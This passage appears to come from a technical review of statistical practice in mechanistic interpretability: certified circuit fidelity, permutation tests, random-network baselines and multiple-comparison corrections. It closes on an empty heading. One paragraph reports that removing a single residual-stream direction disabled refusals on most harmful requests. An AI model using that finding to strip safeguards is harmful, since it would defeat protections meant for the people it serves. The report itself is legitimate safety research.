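Stopping times are random too, and they vary a lot near the threshold. When removing low-variance units left only 128, fidelity was about 0.92. In the main results, betting took 4,725 runs to certify this network's fidelity above 0.90. In a separate comparison of the same setup on five seeds, the median was 1,217 runs, and the middle half of the results ranged from 763 to 3,263. A single stopping time is therefore a poor guide to how many runs the next experiment will need.

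A fidelity claim has to include the swap probability, because the same simplified network scored 0.990 at one probability and 0.689 at another. The measure of disagreement can also matter. Asiaee compared the yes/no score with two measures of how far apart the networks' outputs were. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, all the fidelities were between 0.94 and 0.99 and their intervals overlapped. At 0.5, the yes/no score gave 0.674 and a clipped KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, gave 0.578, and their intervals were about 0.03 apart.

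Asiaee concludes that the choice of measure had no statistically detectable effect at the lower swap probabilities. But a paired comparison on the same trials might well have found a difference.

### Indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small

The second experiment used the IOI task. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on counterfactual prompts, restored the activations of 3 to 13 heads from the original prompts, and calculated the share of the logit difference that this recovered. The limit was 2,000 runs per circuit.

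| Heads in circuit | Mean recovery | Runs to certify above 0.90, Hoeffding | Above 0.90, betting | Above 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 runs, the intervals had half-widths of about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with Hoeffding. With Hoeffding, no circuit reached 0.95 within the budget. The 13-head circuit would have needed about 25,000 runs according to the Hoeffding formula, but needed 357 with betting.

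The 7-head circuit scored slightly lower than the 3-head one. Their separate intervals overlap, and Asiaee doesn't give an interval for the paired difference, so it's unclear whether the additional heads really lowered recovery. The three heads write the name into the output, and their saved activations already contain the results of earlier heads' work on the original prompt, so their high score doesn't mean that they perform the task alone.

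These guarantees apply to one circuit chosen in advance. If a researcher scans many circuits and reports the best, Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number scanned.

### Searching for failures without changing the estimand

A researcher who finds a few failures may want to test more interventions like them. A plain average would then describe the interventions the search preferred, and no longer the declared distribution Π. CIF corrects this with importance weights. The sampler mixes the declared distribution with the search's own choice q̃:

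q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃, and each score gets the weight w = Π(I)/q(I)

The average of wY is then an unbiased estimate of θ. For example, suppose Π selects a certain swap 1% of the time, the search selects it 50% of the time, and α is 0.3. The mixture selects it 15.7% of the time, so its scores get a weight of 0.064. An intervention that the search never selects gets the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α), which is 1.43 here. Hoeffding half-widths grow by that factor, but betting intervals can avoid much of the increase if the weighted scores vary little.

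The researcher has to set the sampling probabilities before seeing the next score, and the guarantee still assumes randomly drawn inputs. Hand-picking difficult prompts breaks that assumption. Zhou and colleagues study audits in which people choose cases freely, with no known probabilities, and conclude that such samples can't estimate average performance. They instead test whether any sufficiently common group of inputs scores below a target. In some of their tests, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

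In practice, weighted searching did not make CIF faster. Asiaee used betting intervals to compare three samplers on five seeds. The two tasks were to show that a fidelity of about 0.55 was below 0.70 and that a fidelity of about 0.92 was above 0.90.

| Sampler | Median runs to show fidelity below 0.70 | Median runs to show fidelity above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the declared distribution | 88 | 1,217 |
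| Search with fixed preferences | 201 | 1,708 |
| Search updated after each batch | 118 | 3,800 |

The comparison measured how soon the interval excluded 0.70, and random sampling had the lowest median on both tasks. The updated search, which Asiaee describes as helpful for finding failures, beat the fixed search on every seed of the first task. It beat random sampling on three of the five seeds, which is too few to show a difference between them. The comparison didn't measure how many failures each sampler found, so a search may still be worthwhile for collecting examples to study.

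### Coverage under repeated checking

Asiaee also tested whether the intervals contained the true value as often as they should. In one setup, the program checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. Across 500 repetitions on one simplified digit classifier, Hoeffding intervals always contained the true value. Betting intervals contained it in as few as 93.0% of repetitions, a rate that the paper's main text describes as at or above the nominal level.

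That description is correct. The appendix shows that the 93.0% coverage is for intervals with a nominal level of 90%, not 95%. Under the same checking rule, 95% intervals had 96.6% coverage and 99% intervals had 99.2%. These runs ended after at most 2,000 samples and didn't include the GPT-2 experiment, but the coverage guarantee is a theorem. The simulations mainly confirm that the code works and that betting intervals are less conservative than Hoeffding intervals.

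### What clipping does to the claim

The theorem requires scores with known limits, but recovery has none. A patch can push the logit difference below its counterfactual value or above its original one. CIF clips recovery to between 0 and 1, so the certificate applies to the mean of the clipped scores.

The difference could be substantial on the IOI task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports faithfulness scores for the published IOI circuit that range from below 0% to well above 100% on individual prompts. A circuit that recovers 0.7 on half the prompts and 1.3 on the rest has a mean recovery of 1.0 but a clipped mean of 0.85. A circuit that doubled the model's logit difference on every prompt would have a perfect clipped score, even though it reproduced the model badly.

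Clipping has the advantage that prompts with high recovery can't offset those with low recovery, so a high clipped mean limits how many prompts can have low recovery. If the clipped mean is above 0.95, fewer than 10% of prompts can have a recovery below 0.5, which an ordinary mean of 0.95 doesn't guarantee.

A researcher who wants the ordinary mean can declare a wider range, say from −1 to 3, if no score could fall outside it. Hoeffding intervals would then be four times as wide, but betting intervals would usually widen less. At a minimum, a paper should report the unclipped mean and the share of prompts that clipping changed.

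### Independent prompts

CIF also assumes that each new input is an independent draw from D. The betting argument needs only the slightly weaker condition that each new score has an expected value of θ, whatever the earlier scores were. Working through prompts in a fixed order, one template after another, violates both conditions, but shuffling the templates or drawing them at random fixes this.

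Random draws from 15 templates still support a claim only about those templates. If mean recovery has a standard deviation of 0.03 across wordings, the average over 15 randomly chosen wordings has a standard error of 0.008 as an estimate for wordings in general. This is larger than the betting interval's half-width of 0.005.

Using one average score per template would be valid for the broader claim, but 15 scores are too few to certify a mean recovery above 0.90. If one template in ten had a recovery of 0 and the others had a recovery of 1, the mean would be exactly 0.90, and 28 randomly chosen templates would all score 1 about 5.2% of the time. Any valid 95% method therefore needs at least 29 templates, even if all of them score 1.

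### Predicting the cost of a certificate

The number of runs depends mostly on how close the true value is to the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a lower limit. They use a yes/no score, which needs no clipping. The researcher patches a set of heads with activations from a donor prompt that has a different correct answer, and the run succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. If the success rate is μ and the claim is that it exceeds τ, any valid stopping rule that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

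log(1/δ) / [μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))]

runs. With a threshold of 0.90, this is about 180 runs if the true rate is 0.95, and about 5,200 if it is 0.91. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. Median costs in their experiments were within a factor of 20 of the limit.

He and colleagues compared their certificates with the common practice of accepting a claim directly from an estimate. In six GPT-2 models, they scored many sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set scored above the threshold. When even the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. Part of that error comes from choosing the best of many sets, so these rates don't isolate the effect of monitoring. The certificates, which correct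 for both selection and monitoring, accepted no such claim in 3,600 attempts.

They then tested the method on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each live test, they recorded the claim and used a pilot study to predict the number of runs needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 runs each, and 89% of the run counts fell within the predicted 80% range. The certificates took 340,000 live runs in total, after a search and pilot that used 8 million interventions on saved activations.

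In five models, 120 to 200 live runs were enough to certify that removing a single direction from the residual stream stopped refusals for more than 90% of harmful requests. On a set of 572 harmful requests, removing the direction cut refusal rates from 65–91% to 1.4% or less.

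## Permutation tests and comparisons with chance

An interval shows how precisely an experiment has measured an effect, but not whether the same analysis could have produced that effect by chance. For example, a circuit that recovers 95% of a model's logit difference is unremarkable if most random circuits of the same size do too. Researchers therefore need to know what results their method gives when there is no real effect.

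### How a permutation test works

A permutation test answers that question by shuffling the data. Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer will be correct, and it is right on 58% of 500 held-out answers. The test has four steps:

1. Shuffle the labels "correct" and "incorrect" at random among the answers, leaving the activations as they are.
2. Train and evaluate a new probe on the shuffled data in exactly the same way.
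3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 B times, and count the number b of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the original.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffled runs reach 58%, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

The formula adds one to both numbers because the original labelling counts as one of the arrangements. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the original is another random labelling, and its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 scores. Leaving out the ones causes too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, b/B is at most 0.05 if no more than one shuffled run matches or beats the original, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The correct formula gives a p-value below 0.05 only if no shuffled run does so, which happens 4.8% of the time.

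The bootstrap keeps each label attached to its activations, so its results centre on the observed 58%. They show how far that figure might be from the probe's true accuracy, and here the interval would run from about 54% to 62%. The shuffled results instead centre on the accuracy the procedure reaches without useful information, which need not be 50%. If 70% of the answers are correct, a probe that always predicts "correct" scores 70%, so an interval that excludes 50% is no evidence that the probe has learned anything.

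The shuffled runs have to repeat every step that used the labels. A researcher who tried 12 layers and reported the best one has to try all 12 in each shuffled run and keep the best. This can take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran 99 repeated searches, so the smallest p-value they could get was 0.01.

### What has to be interchangeable

The p-value is valid only if every shuffled arrangement is as probable as the original under the null hypothesis. Tokens from the same response usually violate this condition. If 50 responses have 200 tokens each, and all the tokens in a response share a label, shuffling the 10,000 token labels individually creates arrangements that could never have occurred. The shuffled scores then vary far too little, and a worthless probe can look highly significant. The researcher should shuffle the 50 response labels instead.

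Templates can cause a similar problem. Suppose a researcher compares a head's effect on prompts with common and rare names, and the common names appear more often in templates where the head has a large effect. If the researcher shuffles the "common" and "rare" labels across all prompts, the difference between templates would look like an effect of the names. Shuffling the labels only within each template avoids this.

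In a paired comparison, the two scores on each prompt are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Swapping them reverses the sign of their difference, so the test flips signs at random. The same method can test whether a single average is zero, if the null hypothesis implies that positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. The four sentence pairs in the TransformerLens notebook all have positive average logit differences. Only one of the 16 possible sign assignments makes all four positive, so the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. A t test on the same four values gives a p-value below 0.001, but it assumes that they come from a normal distribution, and four values are too few to check that assumption.

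When a permutation test shuffles labels between two groups of prompts, the null hypothesis is that both groups have the same distribution of scores. If the groups differ in both size and spread, the test can produce too many false positives when used to check whether their average scores are equal.

### The dead salmon

Besides shuffling labels, researchers can test what a method returns when there is nothing to find by applying it to a network with random weights. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found locations in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

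Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They list studies that obtained plausible explanations of random networks using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a prediction, or sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. Circuit discovery has also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

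For a minimal example of their own, they randomised the weights of BERT, an early Google language model, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the main directions in which these averages vary, correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with what they call nontrivial accuracy.

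Only the correlations closely resemble the salmon result. Testing many components at the 5% level will produce some significant results by chance. The probe's accuracy may be genuine, because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations. The average over a sentence therefore carries information about which words it contains, and the probe can learn from labelled reviews that "awful" is a bad sign. A test with shuffled labels would correctly detect a relationship between the activations and the labels, but it would not show that BERT had learned about sentiment in training.

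| Control | What it removes | What a significant result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | Luck, overfitting and unequal numbers of each label |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The explanation that the input and architecture are enough |
| Random weights except the embeddings | What the network learned after its input layer | The explanation that the learned word vectors are enough |

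### Testing probes against random networks

In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. It uses the same formula as the permutation test, except that b is the number of random networks on which the method scores at least as well as on the trained network. They apply it to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each.

The first task was to classify sentiment in 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none were significantly better than probes on random networks. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, so the trained network may have learned something that 20 comparisons were too few to establish.

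The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers remained significantly better than random networks. The effect sizes were also much smaller than those against a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The paper plots these reductions but doesn't summarise them in a single number.

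In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone predicted about 12% of the variation in location (R² ≈ 0.12), about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations better than the random networks. The reported drop in R² from 0.12 to 0.38 through random layers is an error, because 0.38 is higher than 0.12.

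With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A trained network can be significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20, and no result could remain significant after correcting for tests on 12 layers. A gap of 25 standard deviations gives the same p-value as narrowly beating the best random network. The effect size distinguishes the two cases, although a standard deviation estimated from 20 networks is uncertain by about 16%.

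When a test randomises all the weights and uses the 5% level, up to 5% of tests still give a false positive when training has added nothing. Méloux and colleagues' claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after such a test is therefore too strong.

### Why beating a random network proves little

Méloux and colleagues themselves call this correction "a very low bar for interpretability". A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so many incompatible explanations could pass the test. For example, a sentiment probe might do better on the trained network than on random ones because training taught the model to separate film genres, and some genres get more favourable reviews. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing reviews of the same genre that differ in sentiment.

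A good explanation method can also do badly on tests with random weights. One such test requires a saliency map to change when the researcher randomises the weights of one or more layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) ranked methods by this test and by faithfulness to the model's output, and found that the two rankings differed. The paper warns against using the randomisation test as the main criterion for choosing or rejecting a method.

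### Five tests of a circuit

For circuits, the natural comparison is with other parts of the same trained network. Shi and colleagues designed five tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits from Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known exactly. The other four were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and the induction and docstring circuits in small attention-only transformers. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should lead to "ley"), and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

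The table lists the null hypotheses and results for the four circuits that researchers found in trained models. The percentages in the first row are the shares of inputs on which the circuit outperformed the full model.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejecting it means | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on 40–60% of inputs | Fail | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
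| Independence | Scores with the circuit removed are unrelated to the full model's scores | Fail | Pass (p = 0.669) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail (p = 0.000) | Fail (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Removing an edge has a larger effect than removing a random added edge, over 90% of the time | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
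| Partial necessity, compared with edges outside the circuit | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, compared with edges from the whole model | The same | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

For all three tests in the paper's summary table, a tick means that the test did not reject the null hypothesis, although the caption says the opposite. The synthetic circuits have ticks throughout, the induction circuit has one for independence despite a p-value of 0.669, and the appendix describes retaining the null hypothesis as a pass.

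For the independence test, which is a permutation test, Shi and colleagues recorded two scores for each prompt, one from the full model and one from the model with the circuit knocked out. They then shuffled one list B times and measured how strongly the two lists were related using HSIC, a statistic that can detect curved as well as straight relationships. The printed algorithm divides by B without adding one to the numerator and denominator, which is how the Greater-Than circuit could get a p-value of 0.000. Its HSIC also rounds to 0.000, while the induction circuit has an HSIC of 0.001 and a p-value of 0.669. The p-values therefore don't indicate which task the model could still perform better after its circuit was removed.

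The minimality test compares the effect of removing each circuit edge with the effect of removing an edge that does nothing useful. To estimate the second effect, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. An edge counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't change the score by a significantly larger amount than these random removals do, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. The circuit fails the test if any edge is unnecessary.

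They then removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. Removing edges only one at a time can't show how many are dispensable when some can replace others.

The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit. The main text says that this circuit passed minimality, but the appendix says that only the induction and synthetic circuits did and that fewer than half of the docstring edges could be distinguished from the random ones. The appendix is probably right, since the main text also reports that some docstring edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness.

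### Passing because the test is weak

In the first three tests, the circuit passes if the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely when the experiment is small or noisy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real difference.

With few prompts, the equivalence test can easily miss a real difference between a circuit and the model. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on only 24% of prompts, far below the permitted range of 40–60%. With ten prompts, a test at the 5% level would reject equivalence only if the circuit outperformed the model on at most one prompt or at least nine, so a circuit with a true rate of 24% would pass about 73% of the time. With six prompts or fewer, every circuit would pass.

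A proper equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis by assuming that the win rate lies outside the permitted range. The circuit passes only if the data reject that assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests, here against rates of 40% or less and 60% or more, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies wholly between 40% and 60%. With fewer than about 70 prompts, even an exactly equal split would fail. A circuit with a true win rate of 50% would need about 215 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

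The win rate is also a poor measure of equivalence. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails because its win rate is zero, while one that scores 2 points above the model on half the prompts and 2 points below it on the rest passes. An exact copy of the model never outperforms it, so Shi and colleagues couldn't apply the test to the synthetic circuits and counted them as passing by design.

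Researchers would do better to set a margin for the difference in scores. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit fell short of the model's logit difference by 0.46 on average. If the shortfall had a standard deviation of 1 over 1,000 independent prompts, the 90% confidence interval for the average would run from 0.41 to 0.51. The circuit would then count as equivalent with a margin of 0.6 but not 0.5, so researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the result. Those who care about individual prompts can set the margin for the average absolute difference instead.

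The independence test has a further problem that more data wouldn't solve. Shi and colleagues reason that if the circuit alone performs the task, the model's scores without it will be unrelated to the full model's. But the scores can also be unrelated when the model can do the task without the circuit. For example, if the rest of the model still gave the right answer a lead of exactly 3 on every prompt, that constant score would be unrelated to the full model's scores, and the circuit would pass. The test can also reject a good circuit, because common names might raise both sets of scores slightly even if nothing outside the circuit tracks which name appears twice. Researchers should therefore report how well the model performs without the circuit alongside the test result.

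When researchers' main finding is that there is no difference, they can at least state how large a difference they could have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues do this for their conclusion that circuits for rare and common words perform the same computation. Their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so smaller advantages could easily have gone unnoticed.

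### Beating 96 random circuits out of 100

In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, the circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected, so a weak test makes it less likely to pass. For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and counted how many were less faithful than the candidate. If the candidate's true chance of beating a random circuit were 90%, it would win 95 or more comparisons 5.8% of the time and 96 or more 2.4% of the time. It therefore needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 5% level.

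A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits would win at least 96 of 100 comparisons only 44% of the time. With 1,000 random circuits, it would need about 916 wins to pass and would almost always get them. Researchers can draw as many random circuits as they have the compute to test, so a failure with 100 is often easy to resolve by drawing more.

A permutation test would also require 96 wins out of 100, because four losses give a p-value of 5/101. But its null hypothesis is that the candidate is just another random circuit, whereas Shi and colleagues test whether the candidate beats at least 90% of random circuits. With 1,000 random circuits, the permutation test would require 951 wins, while their test would require 916.

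Neither p-value accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because the calculation treats the circuits' measured faithfulness scores as exact and considers only variation in the draw of random circuits. With few prompts, the candidate could score higher in 97 comparisons on one sample of prompts and in 90 on the next. Repeating the whole comparison on new prompts, or on bootstrap samples of the old ones, would show whether the result depends on which prompts were used.

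### The choice of random circuit

The result depends heavily on which random circuits the researcher uses. Shi and colleagues built theirs by adding random paths between the model's input and output until the circuit had a chosen number of edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

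It is less impressive than it sounds for a small circuit to beat random circuits containing most of the model's edges, because random circuits of that size usually lack something important. If a circuit has 20 edges and a random one keeps each of the model's edges with 90% probability, the random circuit contains all 20 only about 12% of the time. For a circuit of 200 edges, the probability is below one in a billion. The real probabilities differ when random circuits are built from random paths, which don't select edges independently, but large random circuits can still perform poorly because they lack important edges.

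Shi and colleagues use this fact to make the test more informative. If a circuit is the mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain all of it. The induction and docstring circuits did similarly well against random circuits, but random circuits were not equally likely to contain each of them. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal.

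The partial necessity test shows more directly how the choice of reference affects the result. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the edges outside it. When the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. Removing a random circuit can do as much damage as removing the candidate if the random circuit contains a few of the candidate's essential edges.

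When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a counterfactual prompt, removing the circuit for IOI or Greater-Than did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They suspect artefacts of the dataset, though heads that push the output away from the right answer may also contribute. Replacing every activation should bring the IOI logit difference close to zero, since the counterfactual prompt mentions neither name. If only the circuit is replaced, opposing heads outside it stay intact and could push the difference below zero, further from the model's normal score.

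Outperforming random circuits also doesn't show that a circuit is unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit outperformed all 100 sets, yet many of the circuits had quite different edges from one another.

A comparison between circuits can be unfair even when they have the same number of selected edges. Many researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including those the search didn't select, so two circuits with 200 selected edges could be tested with very different numbers of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers should therefore match the number of connections that remain active during the test.

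### Circuits for other tasks

Most random sets of components also contain fewer parts that the model needs for everything than a circuit does. Li and Subramani partly corrected for this by giving their random sets as many MLP blocks and attention heads as the circuit. They drew these sets from outside the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. Without this matching, a random set of the same size would contain mostly attention heads, and removing it might do little damage for that reason alone.

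By this standard, most of their circuits were important. Removing them reduced accuracy more than removing the matched random sets on five of the six tasks, all except Boolean logic. But circuits made of heads and MLP blocks lost most of this advantage when compared with circuits for other tasks. The gap in lost accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 points under relevance patching, a scoring method that uses a different rule for passing credit backwards through the network.

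For circuits made of individual neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. These circuits are much more specific to their tasks, although removing the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. The results show that a circuit can beat a matched random set without being specific to its task. The larger circuits could still be correct, since a model may use the same MLP blocks for many tasks.

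It also helps to compare the overlap between two circuits with the overlap between circuits for other tasks. Measured over heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of 0.23. An index of 0.5 between two EAP-IG circuits therefore isn't evidence that their tasks share a special mechanism, even if random sets would overlap far less.

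### When size distorts the comparison

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, 7,561 of which produced a usable circuit. The mean Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.14. Two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would have an index of 0.003 and share about one edge. The overlap was therefore about 45 times chance, but Mahale comments that "Beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much." The overlap was still low in absolute terms, since two 200-edge circuits with an index of 0.14 share only about 49 edges.

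The same experiment shows how comparison with random circuits can reverse a result. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about the behaviour, for example that it depends on early layers and is spread over many components. The flip rate was the share of circuit pairs whose statements differed. For comparison, Mahale drew 1,000 collections of random circuits with the same sizes as the real ones.

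| Comparison | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Only pairs of the same size | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The discovered circuits are clearly more consistent than random ones when both circuits in a pair have the same size. Pooling all the pairs makes the discovered circuits look less consistent, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. But every random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks in the model, so these circuits all yield the same statement, which lowers the flip rate for random circuits. Although the random circuits matched the discovered ones in size, the pooled comparison mixed these large random circuits with small circuits, whose statements can vary.

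## Multiple comparisons across heads, edges and features

A permutation test or a bootstrap interval controls the error rate of one comparison, but interpretability studies usually make many. Suppose a researcher patches each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and tests every head's average effect at the 5% level. If no head had an effect, about seven would still appear significant on average (0.05 × 144 = 7.2). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9%.

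Testing more components produces more false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had a real effect, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the 0.05 level by chance. Sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features, called latents, so testing every latent would produce a similar number of false positives.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 heads, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests, at or below 5%. The correction can also make a claim easier to support. In Shi and colleagues' minimality test, a circuit passes if no edge is significantly unnecessary, so a stricter threshold makes passing easier.

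Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni with less strict thresholds. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. All the results before that one count as significant. Holm's method keeps every result that Bonferroni keeps, and sometimes more.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Their procedure (BH) compares the kth smallest of m p-values with the threshold k × 0.05/m. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then declares the k smallest p-values significant, including any that missed their own thresholds.

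The table applies all three methods to five p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Results kept** | **2** | **2** | **4** |

If every null hypothesis is true, the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise it is smaller, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) can keep more results. A 5% FDR is an average over repeated studies, so it doesn't mean that each head on the list has a 95% chance of being real, and the heads that barely passed are the most doubtful. BH therefore suits a list of candidates for further testing, while Holm's method is safer when a paper names individual heads as findings.

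A fourth method, the maximum-statistic permutation test, controls the family-wise error rate by simulating the whole scan. For patching effects measured on the same prompts, it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, decide at random whether to flip the sign of its effects, and apply the same decision to all 144 heads.
2. Divide each head's average by its standard error and record the largest absolute value among the 144.
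3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 B times.
4. Give each head the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of recorded maxima at least as large as the head's own value.

Like any sign-flip test, this one assumes symmetry. Flipping signs for whole prompts preserves the correlations between heads. If many heads respond to the same prompts, the largest of the 144 values tends to be smaller than it would be for independent heads, so the test is less strict than Bonferroni.

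The maximum statistic also needs fewer permutations than Bonferroni correction. With B permutations, a separate test for each head can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), and Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 1/2,880. Each head therefore needs at least 2,879 permutations to reach significance, even if its observed statistic is more extreme than every permuted one. Testing all the edges would require at least 649,819 permutations per edge. With the maximum statistic, 999 shared permutations can give any head a corrected p-value as low as 0.001.

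### When the tests are correlated

Heads in one model are not independent, because researchers measure them on the same prompts and later heads take the outputs of earlier heads as input. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is still 7.2, but it makes them cluster, so one sample of prompts might produce none and another might produce 30.

Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any correlation, but they can be much too strict. BH's guarantee holds when tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Heads that oppose one another may not meet that condition. Under arbitrary dependence, the guaranteed limit on the FDR rises by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. For 144 heads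 the factor is 5.55, so a researcher has to run BH at 0.9% to guarantee an FDR of at most 5%.

Dependence causes a different problem when the heads themselves are the observations. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares heads that retrieve facts from long texts with other heads. Because heads in a layer share their inputs, the study shuffles the labels "retrieval" and "non-retrieval" only within layers.

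E-values avoid the difficulty with BH. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against that hypothesis. The player's wealth in a betting interval is an example. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, sort the e-values from largest to smallest and find the largest k for which

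kth largest e-value ≥ m/(k × 0.05)

The e-BH procedure keeps the k largest e-values, and the FDR is then provably at most 5% under any dependence. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that this is the same as running BH on the reciprocals of the e-values. The guarantee also holds if the researcher monitors the results and stops early, but the procedure will often find fewer effects than BH when BH's assumptions hold.

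A single test at the 5% level needs an e-value of 20. With 144 heads, a single discovery needs 2,880, while 20 discoveries need 144 each. The higher thresholds take fewer extra runs to reach than their size suggests, because wealth grows roughly exponentially when the null hypothesis is false. If it grows at a constant rate, reaching 144 takes about 1.7 times as many runs as reaching 20, and reaching 2,880 takes about 2.7 times as many. Asiaee names FDR control with e-values, in place of Bonferroni correction, as the next step for the certification framework.

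### Corrections in recent papers

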